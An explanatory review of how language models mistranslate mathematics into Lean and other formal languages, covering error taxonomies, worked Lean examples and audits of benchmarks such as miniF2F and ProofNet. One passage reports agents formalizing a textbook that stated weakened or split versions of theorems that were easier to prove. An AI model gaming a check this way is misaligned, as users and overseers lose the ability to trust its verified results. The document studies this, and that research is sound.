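# Translation errors when language models turn natural language into formal representations

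## What a formal checker guarantees and what it leaves open

A formal language has exact rules of form and meaning, so a computer program can check or run text written in it. Mathematicians use Lean to write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes the actions available to an agent, such as a delivery robot, along with a starting situation and a goal. SQL is the usual language for querying databases. Writing any of these languages takes training, and large language models now do much of this writing by translating theorems, tasks and questions that people state in ordinary language.

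That text is the specification of what the machine is to prove, achieve or retrieve. A mistranslation is a specification that the machine accepts but that differs in meaning from what the person asked for.

A proof checker rejects an invalid proof, however fluently a language model has written it. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, counts proof-writing among the best uses of language models. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

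### From a request to a result

Work in all three languages follows the same pipeline. A person writes a request, and a language model translates it into a specification. A checker or solver then processes the specification and returns a verified theorem, a plan or a table.

In Lean, a human or a machine writes a proof of the formal statement, and the kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. A proof that the kernel accepts establishes that formal statement. A planner searches a PDDL description for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The plan it returns reaches the goal if actions have exactly the effects that the description gives them. A database engine uses the data in its tables to answer the query it receives correctly.

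These guarantees are strong, but they hold only relative to the specification. The kernel, the planner and the database engine don't receive the original request, so they can't compare the specification with it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the Lean pipeline into five steps, from the informal problem to the reported score, and places the "trust boundary" at just one of them, the kernel's check. The steps before and after it need some other kind of assurance.

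The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks, each of which rules out more ways to err or cheat, but all of them are meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to the intended one. The first is the double check mark that the editor shows beside a proved theorem. The second lists the axioms behind the proof, which exposes unfinished parts, and the third replays the stored proof through the kernel. The strictest check uses a tool called comparator and is meant for proofs from sources that may try to mislead, a group in which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes down the theorem in advance, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that theorem.

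The kernel is software too, and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one, and even with comparator in use (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). An independently written checker did not have this bug. Such bugs can be fixed, but fixing the kernel cannot settle whether a theorem is the one its author intended.

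### Well-formed and faithful

A specification is well-formed if the compiler, parser or database engine accepts it, whatever it means. It is faithful if it means the same thing as the natural-language source.

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example of a false statement that compiles. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version makes the claim for all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It looks right, though a mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error quickly. It compiles because a false statement breaks no rule of the language, but Lean will never accept a proof of it.

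*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations compile but are unfaithful to the original statement. It tested eight translation systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. The paper's own agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced text that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed when two language models also had to judge the translation faithful. Human reviewers read every rejected translation and confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these rates. Revising a translation until it compiles can change the theorem's meaning. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement came from translations that failed the faithfulness test.

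Newer models make far fewer of these errors. A follow-up review of 54 rejected translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 attributed only 4 of the rejections to mistakes by the translator and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. However, textbook statements are fairly easy to translate, and results in other formal languages have been worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

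"The same meaning" is itself hard to define, since one sentence can have many acceptable formal versions. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a sentence N, and attach a probability to each. They call a candidate F ε-faithful to N when

$$P(T \text{ proves that } F \text{ and } I \text{ are equivalent}) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

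Here I is an acceptable version drawn at random, T is the background theory, and ε is the share of disagreement that the definition tolerates. The definition handles differences of notation well, but taken literally it is much too permissive for theorems. If T proves both F and I, it also proves that they are equivalent, so "2 + 2 = 4" would count as faithful to every theorem of T. Faithfulness must therefore be stricter than provable equivalence, but there is no agreed definition of how much stricter. In a cross-check of their own results, Zhang and colleagues accept an equivalence only if the proof in each direction uses the statement it starts from.

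### Five ways to miss the intended statement

What a mistranslation does depends on its logical relation to the intended statement. Fermat's Last Theorem can illustrate all the cases.

| Formal statement | Relation to the intended statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | Fails although the intended statement holds | a, b and c may be zero |
| Stronger | Implies the intended statement | a, b and c may be any non-zero integers |
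| Weaker | Follows from the intended statement but says less | n is always 4 |
| Vacuous | Its assumptions cannot all hold | a, b and c are positive and add up to zero |
| About something else | Has no useful bearing on the intended statement | aⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ + aⁿ |

A prover cannot prove a false statement, but it may also fail to prove a true one that is difficult, so a failed search doesn't show which kind of statement it was given. One remedy is to search for a disproof as well. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean led by Google DeepMind, regularly runs automatic provers to try to both prove and disprove its statements, and inspecting the results mostly turns up faulty statements.

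If a stronger statement is proved, the intended result follows, but the stronger statement may be false, as Fermat's Last Theorem would be if it allowed n = 2. A theorem becomes stronger when it loses an assumption, since it then covers more cases, and weaker when it loses part of its conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues blur this distinction by listing missing hypotheses among the omissions that weaken a statement. Their example comes from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, the exercise is to show that some subspace meets the map's null space only in zero and is still sent onto the map's whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. However, the result holds without it, because any complement of the null space will do, and the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard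 axioms, supplies a complement in every dimension. A proof of the Lean statement would therefore solve the exercise, even though the statement differs from the textbook's.

Weaker statements are more troublesome, because the proof goes through and nothing prompts anyone to look again. One benchmark problem in the same audit asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality occurs. Its Lean version contains only the inequality, so the kernel will accept a proof that omits the equality cases. An unintended extra assumption also weakens a statement, though sometimes the proof doesn't use it. *Formal Conjectures* initially included such an assumption in Erdős Problem 124. The AI system Aristotle proved the statement without using the assumption, and so proved more than the formal statement required.

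In the extreme case, the formal statement is vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other. Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so a proof exists and may be very short. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, a theorem about a number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. Real cases are harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals in a standard mathematical reference work. The Lean version had passed as "faithful" under back-translation, which turns the formal text back into ordinary language for comparison with the source. A later review of the proof showed that two assumptions, one about the order of the zeros and one about the completeness of the list, contradicted each other.

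A formal statement can also be true and proved without expressing the original problem. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a problem with the answer 129 became the claim that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. Of 314 proved statements in that paper, 73.6% were true and non-trivial, but only an estimated 43% or so were faithful, a rough figure based on one person's reading of 45 examples. The same reading found faithful statements that the prover had failed to prove, so the paper treats a missing proof as an open question, never as evidence of an error. Mohammad and Sheikh point out that searching for counterexamples catches false statements but cannot tell a true but wrong statement from the intended one, so it would not have caught the error in the 129 problem.

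Automation probably makes errors that the checker doesn't flag more common among the results that reach a user. Weakened and vacuous statements are easier to prove than the originals, so a system that tries several translations and keeps the ones it can prove will tend to keep the weakened and vacuous ones. Similarly, a planner can satisfy a goal more easily when a condition is missing, and a database engine will answer a query with a missing filter without reporting an error.

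### The same problem in software

In formal verification, a developer proves that a program meets its specification, so the proof is only as good as the specification. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, trace this observation back to 1985. They give the example of a sorting routine whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the input's elements. Goldweber and colleagues then tested the specifications of six real verified systems and found ten errors, with at least one in every system. In Amazon's encryption library, the specification was so loose that an encryption routine could return a single zero byte for every message and still pass. The library's actual code appeared to be correct, but the proof did not guarantee this. Experts wrote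 those specifications by hand, whereas language models now produce specifications in bulk, often for people who cannot read them.

### What a readable formal step might add

One view is that formalization makes an AI system's work far easier to check, because a human has to read less of it. The AI company Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, according to Xena, while the statement of the theorem takes about two. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof and read the statement. Experience with software gives this view some support. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems and found 16. None was in the verified protocols. All were at the interface between verified code and unverified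 parts, including two in the specifications, and these parts were usually a few hundred lines long. Kleppmann expects a similar benefit for AI-written code. He argues that a specification is much easier to write than a proof, and that what gets lost between natural and formal language "seems like a manageable risk".

The opposing worry is that people must still judge whether the formal statement matches what was meant, which no program can settle. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article on specifications for AI-written code, argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and many users cannot read one. Statements can also be long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library, and an error in any of them could change what the conjecture says.

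A readable formal step may let people check an AI system's work, or it may only move the uncertainty from the proof to the translation. The checker's output looks the same in both cases. Which one happens depends on how often translations go wrong, how many of the errors automatic tests catch, and whether people notice the rest when they read the formal text.

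## How mathematical statements change meaning when translated into Lean

A textbook theorem may omit details that any mathematician would fill in the same way, such as what kind of number n is or that a set is nonempty. Lean requires these details to be explicit, so whoever translates the theorem has to choose them, and many wrong choices still compile.

Language models have been used to translate mathematics into formal languages for several years. In 2022, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, showed that a general-purpose model could translate competition problems after seeing only a few worked examples.

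Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALRX*, catalogued what goes wrong. They read about 2,000 pairs in which the Lean statement did not match the original and sorted the errors into 28 types, in three groups:

- Semantic errors (15 types) change the mathematical content, for example through a wrong function or a misplaced "for every".
- Constraint errors (11 types) misstate the conditions under which the claim holds, for example by dropping an assumption or shifting a range.
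- Implementation errors (2 types) arise where Lean's own rules differ from mathematical convention.

The catalogue doesn't show how common each type is. Wang and colleagues publish counts, but these are counts of errors that a language model was asked to insert into correct statements.

### Translating one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh take a standard result from analysis as their example: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 including both endpoints. Their faithful Lean version reads:

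```lean
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Everything before the last colon introduces objects and assumptions, and the claim comes after it.

| Lean text | In words |
|---|---|
| `{K : Set ℝ}` | K is a set of real numbers |
| `(hK : IsCompact K)` | Assume that K is compact (`hK` is only a label) |
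| `(hne : K.Nonempty)` | Assume that K has at least one element |
| `{f : ℝ → ℝ}` | f takes a real number and returns a real number |
| `(hf : ContinuousOn f K)` | Assume that f is continuous on K |
| `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) is at most f(x) |

The translator first chooses a type for each object. Here K is a set of real numbers, although the English sentence doesn't mention real numbers and the theorem holds in much more general spaces. The Lean version is therefore faithful in a first analysis course but too narrow in a topology course. A wrong type can also make a theorem false. Wang and colleagues give the example of Bézout's theorem, that the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b equals ax + by for some integers x and y. If x and y have to be natural numbers, the theorem fails for 2 and 3, because 2x + 3y can't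 equal their greatest common divisor, 1.

Such errors can look harmless even to specialists. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that replaced the group with a monoid, a similar structure whose elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, although they treat the change as a difference of convention that no test based on proofs can detect. A counterexample is the map that sends each pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b, which is a homomorphism between monoids under addition. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, so the kernel is trivial, but the map is not injective because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1.

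Next the translator looks for the right definitions in Mathlib. The library distinguishes functions continuous everywhere (`Continuous`) from functions continuous on a given set (`ContinuousOn`). If a theorem about functions continuous on an interval is translated with `Continuous`, it no longer applies directly to 1/x on the interval from 1 to 2, because 1/x is not continuous at 0. Lean reports an error if a model invents a name that Mathlib lacks, but usually not if the model picks an existing name with the wrong meaning. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, mention translations that use `Summable` when the source only claims that a sequence has a limit. `Summable` means that the terms add up to a finite total, which is false for the sequence 1, 1, 1, … even though it has a limit. Units cause similar errors. Lean's sine function takes radians, so a translation that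 writes 45 for 45 degrees refers to a different angle.

English leaves out most when it comes to assumptions. The sentence about compact sets never mentions that K has any elements, so a word-for-word translation omits that condition:

```lean
theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This version compiles but is false. The empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, but it has no point where a function could attain a maximum. A faithful translation must add the assumption that the set is nonempty, which the source doesn't state. A reviewer who only compared the two lists of assumptions would mark the correct translation as wrong.

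An assumption can also be there but say the wrong thing. One problem that Wang and colleagues reviewed concerns n distinct positive integers a₁, …, aₙ. The Lean version expressed "distinct" like this:

```lean
∀ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ∀ j ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, i ≠ j ∧ a i ≠ a j
```

In words, the condition is that for all i and j from 1 to n, i differs from j *and* aᵢ differs from aⱼ. The translator should have written "*if* i differs from j, *then* aᵢ differs from aⱼ", which changes only one symbol. The incorrect condition also covers i = j = 1, where it requires 1 to differ from 1. No list of numbers can satisfy it, so the statement is vacuous. Wang and colleagues classify this error as a misused logical connective.

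The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. The third version from Mohammad and Sheikh has the same assumptions as the faithful one but swaps the two phrases in the conclusion:

```lean
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x can depend on y, so we can choose x = y, since f(y) ≤ f(y). The statement therefore has a one-line proof that uses neither compactness nor continuity. Mohammad and Sheikh call this the kind of failure most likely to occur in practice, because it remains provable. That reasoning seems slightly off, since provability doesn't make a model more likely to write the statement, though it does make the error more likely to go undetected.

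Finally, the translated conclusion must be as strong as the original. To attain a maximum, f must reach its largest value at some point of K. A translation that only puts an upper limit on f would be weaker. For example, the function x² stays below 1 on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 but has no largest value there. Wang and colleagues list this confusion as a separate error type. A translated conclusion can also require too few objects. One problem in the catalogue requires infinitely many sequences of natural numbers in which the sum of the first n terms is always divisible by 2n³. The Lean version requires only one such sequence, and 0, 0, 0, … is enough because Lean's natural numbers include zero.

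### Lean's arithmetic

Some translations match the original symbol for symbol and still mean something else. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 7/2 is 3. Dividing by zero gives 0, even for real numbers.

These rules exist because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. They don't lead to contradictions. Mathlib's theorem that (a/b)·b = a, for instance, carries the assumption that b is not zero. But they can change what a statement claims without any visible sign. Take the exercise "show that n² − 2n + 1 is at least 0 for every natural number n":

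```lean
theorem square_bound (n : ℕ) : n^2 - 2*n + 1 ≥ 0
```

The part in parentheses declares n to be a natural number. On paper, the claim holds because the expression equals (n − 1)², but in Lean it holds because no natural number is less than 0, so the proof can ignore the expression. For n = 1, the expression equals 0 on paper but 1 in Lean, where 1 − 2 gives 0 and adding 1 gives 1. If the exercise had asked for the identity n² − 2n + 1 = (n − 1)², the same translation would have made it false. Declaring n to be an integer (`n : ℤ`) solves both problems.

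Division by zero can turn a true statement into a false one:

```lean
theorem reciprocal (x : ℝ) : 1 / x ≠ 0
```

A mathematician who reads "the reciprocal of a real number x is never zero" assumes that x is not zero, since 1/0 is undefined. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so a direct translation of the statement is false unless the translator adds the assumption `x ≠ 0`.

Sometimes the convention instead makes a missing assumption harmless. As an example of a missing premise, Wang and colleagues use the claim that, for real numbers a and b, if a · 1/b = 1, then a = b. They say it lacks the assumption that b is not zero, but the claim doesn't need that assumption in Lean. If b were 0, a · 1/b would be 0 in Lean, so the premise already rules that case out.

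Parentheses are the other source of implementation errors. The identity a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² − 2ab + 2b²)(a² + 2ab + 2b²) is still well-formed without the parentheses around the first factor, but Lean then multiplies only 2b² by the second factor. Lean has tools that convert between types of number during a proof, but Wang and colleagues point out that none of them can repair a statement that is already wrong.

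### Unfaithful but still true

The exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook that Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticized is a useful test of what "wrong" means. It is exercise 3.8 in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems with Lean translations. Slightly simplified, the Lean statement is:

```lean
theorem axler_3_8 {F V W : Type*} [Field F]
    [AddCommGroup V] [Module F V]
    [AddCommGroup W] [Module F W] (L : V →ₗ[F] W) :
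    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ LinearMap.ker L = ⊥ ∧
      Submodule.map L U = LinearMap.range L
```

The first three lines introduce two vector spaces, V and W, and a linear map L from V to W. The last two state that some subspace U meets the null space of L only in zero (`U ⊓ LinearMap.ker L = ⊥`) and L sends U onto its whole range. Adding the missing assumption would take one more item, `[FiniteDimensional F V]`.

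The statement is true without it, because any complement of the null space can serve as U. Every vector v in V is then a sum k + u, with k in the null space and u in U. Since L(v) = L(k) + L(u) = L(u), L maps U onto its whole range. Mathlib contains the theorem that every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

The same omission would make another exercise false. In finite dimensions, a linear map from V to itself that never sends two different vectors to the same vector must reach all of V. This fails for infinite sequences, because the map that takes (a₁, a₂, …) to (0, a₁, a₂, …) never sends two different sequences to the same sequence, but it also never reaches a sequence that starts with 1. The text of the two Lean statements doesn't show whether the missing words matter, so a reader has to work through the mathematics to find out.

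Other supposed errors are also harmless. One problem in Wang and colleagues' catalogue asks how many subsets of {1, …, 100} contain no two consecutive numbers, and the Lean version counts subsets of {0, …, 99}. The catalogue lists this as a shifted range, but adding 1 to every element pairs each such subset of {0, …, 99} with one of {1, …, 100}, so the count is the same. Dai and colleagues classify a similar case inconsistently. They give replacing "any field of size 2" with Lean's standard two-element field as an example of changed meaning, but later list the same replacement as a difference of notation. The notational reading is better, because all two-element fields are isomorphic. Studies treat such cases differently, which affects the error rates they report.

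### How often models get it wrong

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of a leading translation model's formalizations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the source. Four kinds of error, including altered quantifiers, dropped assumptions and wrong types, accounted for 94% of these cases. The 19% figure is hard to rely on because they don't name the model or make clear how the pilot's 400 outputs relate to a set of 384 that two experts labeled.

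A model can mistranslate a problem because it misreads the mathematics or because it doesn't know Lean well enough. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two Lean experts examine 100 machine translations, and the experts identified six common errors. Three were misreadings of the problem: misunderstanding what it asks, getting a mathematical concept wrong or leaving it out, and getting a condition or conclusion wrong or leaving it out. The other three occurred after the model had understood the problem: choosing the wrong Lean object, getting the logical structure wrong, and leaving types undeclared or mismatched.

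In one problem, a customer wants at least 550 donuts, sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to show that the lowest possible cost is $344.54. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model built for translation into Lean, priced each donut at $7.49, which would bring the bill to over $4,000. A version of Claude 4 interpreted the problem correctly but called a rounding function that doesn't exist in Lean. The compiler can catch the nonexistent function but not the wrong price, although it would reject Kimina's version anyway because of a type error. Wu and colleagues report that their own model made fewer errors of both kinds than Kimina, but that comparison uses labels from GPT-4o, not the experts, for about 10,000 outputs. On one benchmark, FormalMATH-Lite, their larger model's first attempt was provably equivalent to a human-written version for 40.5% of problems. This figure somewhat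 understates the model's accuracy because the automatic check misses some equivalent statements.

Whether a model misread the mathematics or misused Lean matters for repair, because the compiler's error messages concern only Lean. Dai and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V4-Pro on the 186 problems of ProofNet#, a revised version of ProofNet. They compared a single attempt with three methods that use Lean's compiler. The first returns error messages to the model for up to three retries. The second generates four translations and keeps the first that compiles. In the third, the model fills in a structured form, which a short program turns into Lean, and revises the form if the result doesn't compile. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each output had the same meaning as the reference translation or, if the output didn't compile, whether it would have the same meaning once fixed.

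| Method | Compiles, right meaning | Compiles, wrong meaning | Right meaning, doesn't compile | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| Retries with error messages | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |
| First of four that compiles | 131 | 11 | 37 | 7 |
| Structured form | 129 | 11 | 39 | 7 |

Most of the gain came from statements that already had the right meaning but were not valid Lean. Each method fixed 23 of these 61. The ones that no method fixed usually failed because they used a plausible but nonexistent Mathlib name, and the error message doesn't give the right one.

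With retries, the number of wrong meanings fell only from 16 to 10, but 14 of the original 16 errors disappeared and 8 new ones appeared. The error messages are unlikely to have fixed the 14 that Dai and colleagues describe as rescued, because Lean had accepted those statements and had no errors to report. A different prompt, or ordinary variation in the model's or the judge's answers, is a more likely explanation. On miniF2F, a set of olympiad problems whose statements need less of Mathlib, fewer translations failed to compile, but the share that compiled with the wrong meaning was about the same (9.8%, against 8.6% on ProofNet#). Better knowledge of the library would therefore not remove the errors of meaning.

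The results of Dai and colleagues are more favorable to compiler feedback than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that nearly half of their agent's gain in compiled translations came from unfaithful ones. In Dai's study, wrong statements fell from 14% to about 7% of those that compiled. The two studies used different models, problems and judges, and a difference in how strict the judges were could alone explain much of the gap.

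Statements change meaning more often when an agent translates a whole book and also has to prove what it writes. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. The agents stated and fully proved 84 of the book's 175 results and stated another 12 with incomplete proofs. DeepSeek V4-Pro then compared 95 of the Lean statements with the book and judged that 40 (42%) diverged from it. Two of the researchers, both with Lean expertise, checked 20 of these verdicts and agreed with all ten approvals and eight of the ten rejections. If the same share of all 40 rejections is right, about a third of the statements diverge, though ten rejections is a small sample to extrapolate from.

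Most of the confirmed divergences made the work easier. One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. The Lean version of one theorem assumes a bound on the size of a matrix that the book doesn't. A theorem about matrices of any size n became seven theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7. Lean's kernel accepts all of these statements. A rule that the number of unfinished proofs must not rise, with limited exceptions, probably encouraged the agents to state what they could prove.

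The audit also repeats the Axler problem. One theorem in the book assumes that certain matrices are positive semi-definite, but the Lean version proves the result without that assumption. Under the audit's rules, a statement that implies the original counts as "stronger" and is acceptable. The judge still classed the Lean version as divergent, and Meek and colleagues agree with the verdict while calling that version mathematically correct.

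Meek and colleagues applied the same test to two other AI-formalized projects and found divergence rates of 18% and 25%. In the second project, nearly all the "original" statements were comments the AI system had written, so the 25% mostly measures how often the formal statements differed from the system's own description of them. Meek and colleagues suggest that the rate in their own project was higher because Mathlib covers so little of their subject. That is plausible, but the three projects also used different agents.

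All these figures come from models that newer ones now outperform. They are probably too pessimistic for single statements from standard textbooks, since Zhang and colleagues found few real mistakes in their follow-up review of newer models. That review doesn't show how the newer models would do on a book like the one Meek and colleagues chose, where the agent has to write many of the definitions itself and benefits from stating less.

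### When the wording changes

If a model understands a theorem, rephrasing the theorem should not affect its translation into Lean. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026, *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*) wrote 60 rules for rewording a statement without changing its meaning, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever" or "abelian group" with "commutative group". They applied the rules to problems from ProofNet# and miniF2F and compared how seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, translated the original and reworded versions.

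Rewording a statement often changed the outcome, mainly because one or both translations failed to compile. In one case, the model o1 used Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup` when given "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", but used `SimpleGroup`, which doesn't exist, when given "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple". When both translations compiled, they were usually almost identical. This suggests that rewording affects the models' ability to write valid Lean more than their understanding of the mathematics.

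Feng and colleagues' figures need caution because they are incompatible with each other. They report that the two translations agreed in 19% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model. But they count a pair as agreeing only if both translations compile, and for the four OpenAI models both compiled in just 7% to 21% of pairs. The compile rates are also strangely low. No OpenAI model reached 20% on ProofNet#, where Dai and colleagues measured 60% for a single attempt by DeepSeek V4-Pro. Something in the experiment may have rejected valid code.

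In one of Feng and colleagues' two worked examples, the exercise is to prove that, for n greater than 1, the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. Given the original wording, o3 wrote that no group structure exists on the integers modulo n. When "Prove that" was changed to "We show that", it wrote that some element has no multiplicative inverse. Feng and colleagues count this as damage because the first translation was equivalent to the benchmark's reference translation and the second is weaker.

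But the original translation is false, because Lean's `Group (ZMod n)` doesn't specify the group operation, and the integers modulo n form a group under addition. The reworded prompt produced a statement that is much closer to the exercise and is true because 0 has no multiplicative inverse. If the original translation is equivalent to the reference, the reference is false too.

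## Error rates in published collections of formal mathematical statements

A false reference translation, as this one appears to be, affects more than one comparison. Researchers use collections of Lean statements as exam questions for provers and as answer keys for translators, so one bad statement distorts the results of every system that they test on it. Three collections come up most often:

| Collection | Year | Entries | Source of the problems | Who wrote the Lean statements |
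|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 2021 | 488 | School-level textbooks and competitions, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad | People |
| ProofNet | 2023 | 371 | Undergraduate textbooks | People |
| FormalMATH | 2025 | 5,560 | School competitions to undergraduate mathematics | Language models, with human review |

Each entry pairs a problem in English with a Lean statement. Researchers score a prover by giving it the Lean statements and counting how many it can prove, with Lean's kernel checking the proofs. They score a translator by giving it the English problems. A person or a language model judges the output, or a program runs an equivalence check, which tries to prove that the output and the reference translation imply each other.

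Neither score tests the Lean statements in the collection. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit, points out that these statements come without proofs, and that only the people who published them have judged whether they match the English. Two older collections, miniF2F and ProofNet, were first available in Lean 3, whose code doesn't run in Lean 4, so other people had to convert them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't say which one they tested.

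### ProofNet

Poiroux (2024), in *ProofNet fix*, a post on the Lean community's chat forum, estimated that more than a quarter of ProofNet's Lean 4 statements differed in meaning from the English. Many of the errors were already in the Lean 3 original. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) checked the collection by hand and reported in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* that 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) were wrong in the Lean 4 versions then in circulation. Dai and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used the team's corrected version, ProofNet#, in their experiments.

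In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 expert-labeled statements for measuring how well language models judge translations. While building it, they found errors of meaning in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements and 16.4% of miniF2F's.

The highest figure comes from *Ground False*, which found that 204 of 367 ProofNet statements (56%) were unfaithful. Of the 367, 104 (28%) were false, and another 100 (27%) were not false but still didn't match the English. The audit combined Lean checks, a language-model judge and human review, and it produced a second corrected version of ProofNet, called ProofNet-Verified.

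### miniF2F

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared every entry in miniF2F with the English text and, for competition problems, with the original wording. They found that the English and the Lean did not match in more than half of the entries, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. By their count, about 40% of the Lean statements contained an error.

Sixteen statements were impossible to prove. In one of them, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, and the problem is to find r³ + 1/r³. The answer is 5778, and the Lean version looks like a direct transcription, with r^(1/3) for the cube root. But Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers in a way that suits advanced mathematics, and by that definition (−8)^(1/3) is 1, not −2 as in school textbooks. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the assumption, and for those values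 r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so it can't be 5778.

Far more often, the Lean version was too easy. One problem is to find the largest value of an expression in three nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, but the Lean statement requires a proof only that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it can equal 112. Another problem is to find x when the infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + …)) equals 9. The Lean version stops one step early, at 9 = √(x + 9), and omits the answer, 72.

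Some of the corrections, however, don't fix real errors. Ospanov and colleagues class one statement as "excessively simplified" because it describes the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1 by four real coordinates instead of as elements of a plane. The coordinates define the same two points, and most mathematicians would call the original version faithful. They also removed three assumptions from another problem, each requiring a denominator to be nonzero. Anyone who writes a fraction on paper takes that for granted.

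The corrected miniF2F has two versions. In the simplified version, miniF2F-v2s, the English and Lean statements match, and both may include the answer. In the competition version, miniF2F-v2c, the solver has to find the answer, as a contestant would.

The competition version also has flaws. One multiple-choice question has 0, 1 and log₂ 5 among its options in English, but the options in the Lean statement are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The Lean statement is still provable because the right answer is 2, but it isn't the question that contestants saw. In other problems, the Lean statement has a blank for the answer. One is to find all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x, and a prover could fill the blank with "the set of pairs for which x^(y²) = y^x". The kernel would accept the resulting proof, so someone still has to check whether the answer solves the problem or only restates it.

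In *ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu applied an automatic similarity score to the miniF2F test problems that the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved. The score flagged 15.2% of them as mismatched, although the kernel accepted every proof. They note that this is close to the expert rate of 16.4% from Chen and colleagues. This is weak support for the score, because two methods can flag the same share of statements without flagging the same statements.

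### Newer collections

Later collections contain errors too. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean forum about errors in ProverBench, complained that "this happens every time there is a new benchmark". *Ground False* applied its procedure to six collections besides ProofNet and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements in each were unfaithful. It attributes the range mainly to how carefully people had assembled each collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on FormalMATH and certified 141 faults, but such certificates cover only false or vacuous statements, so the count excludes weakened ones.

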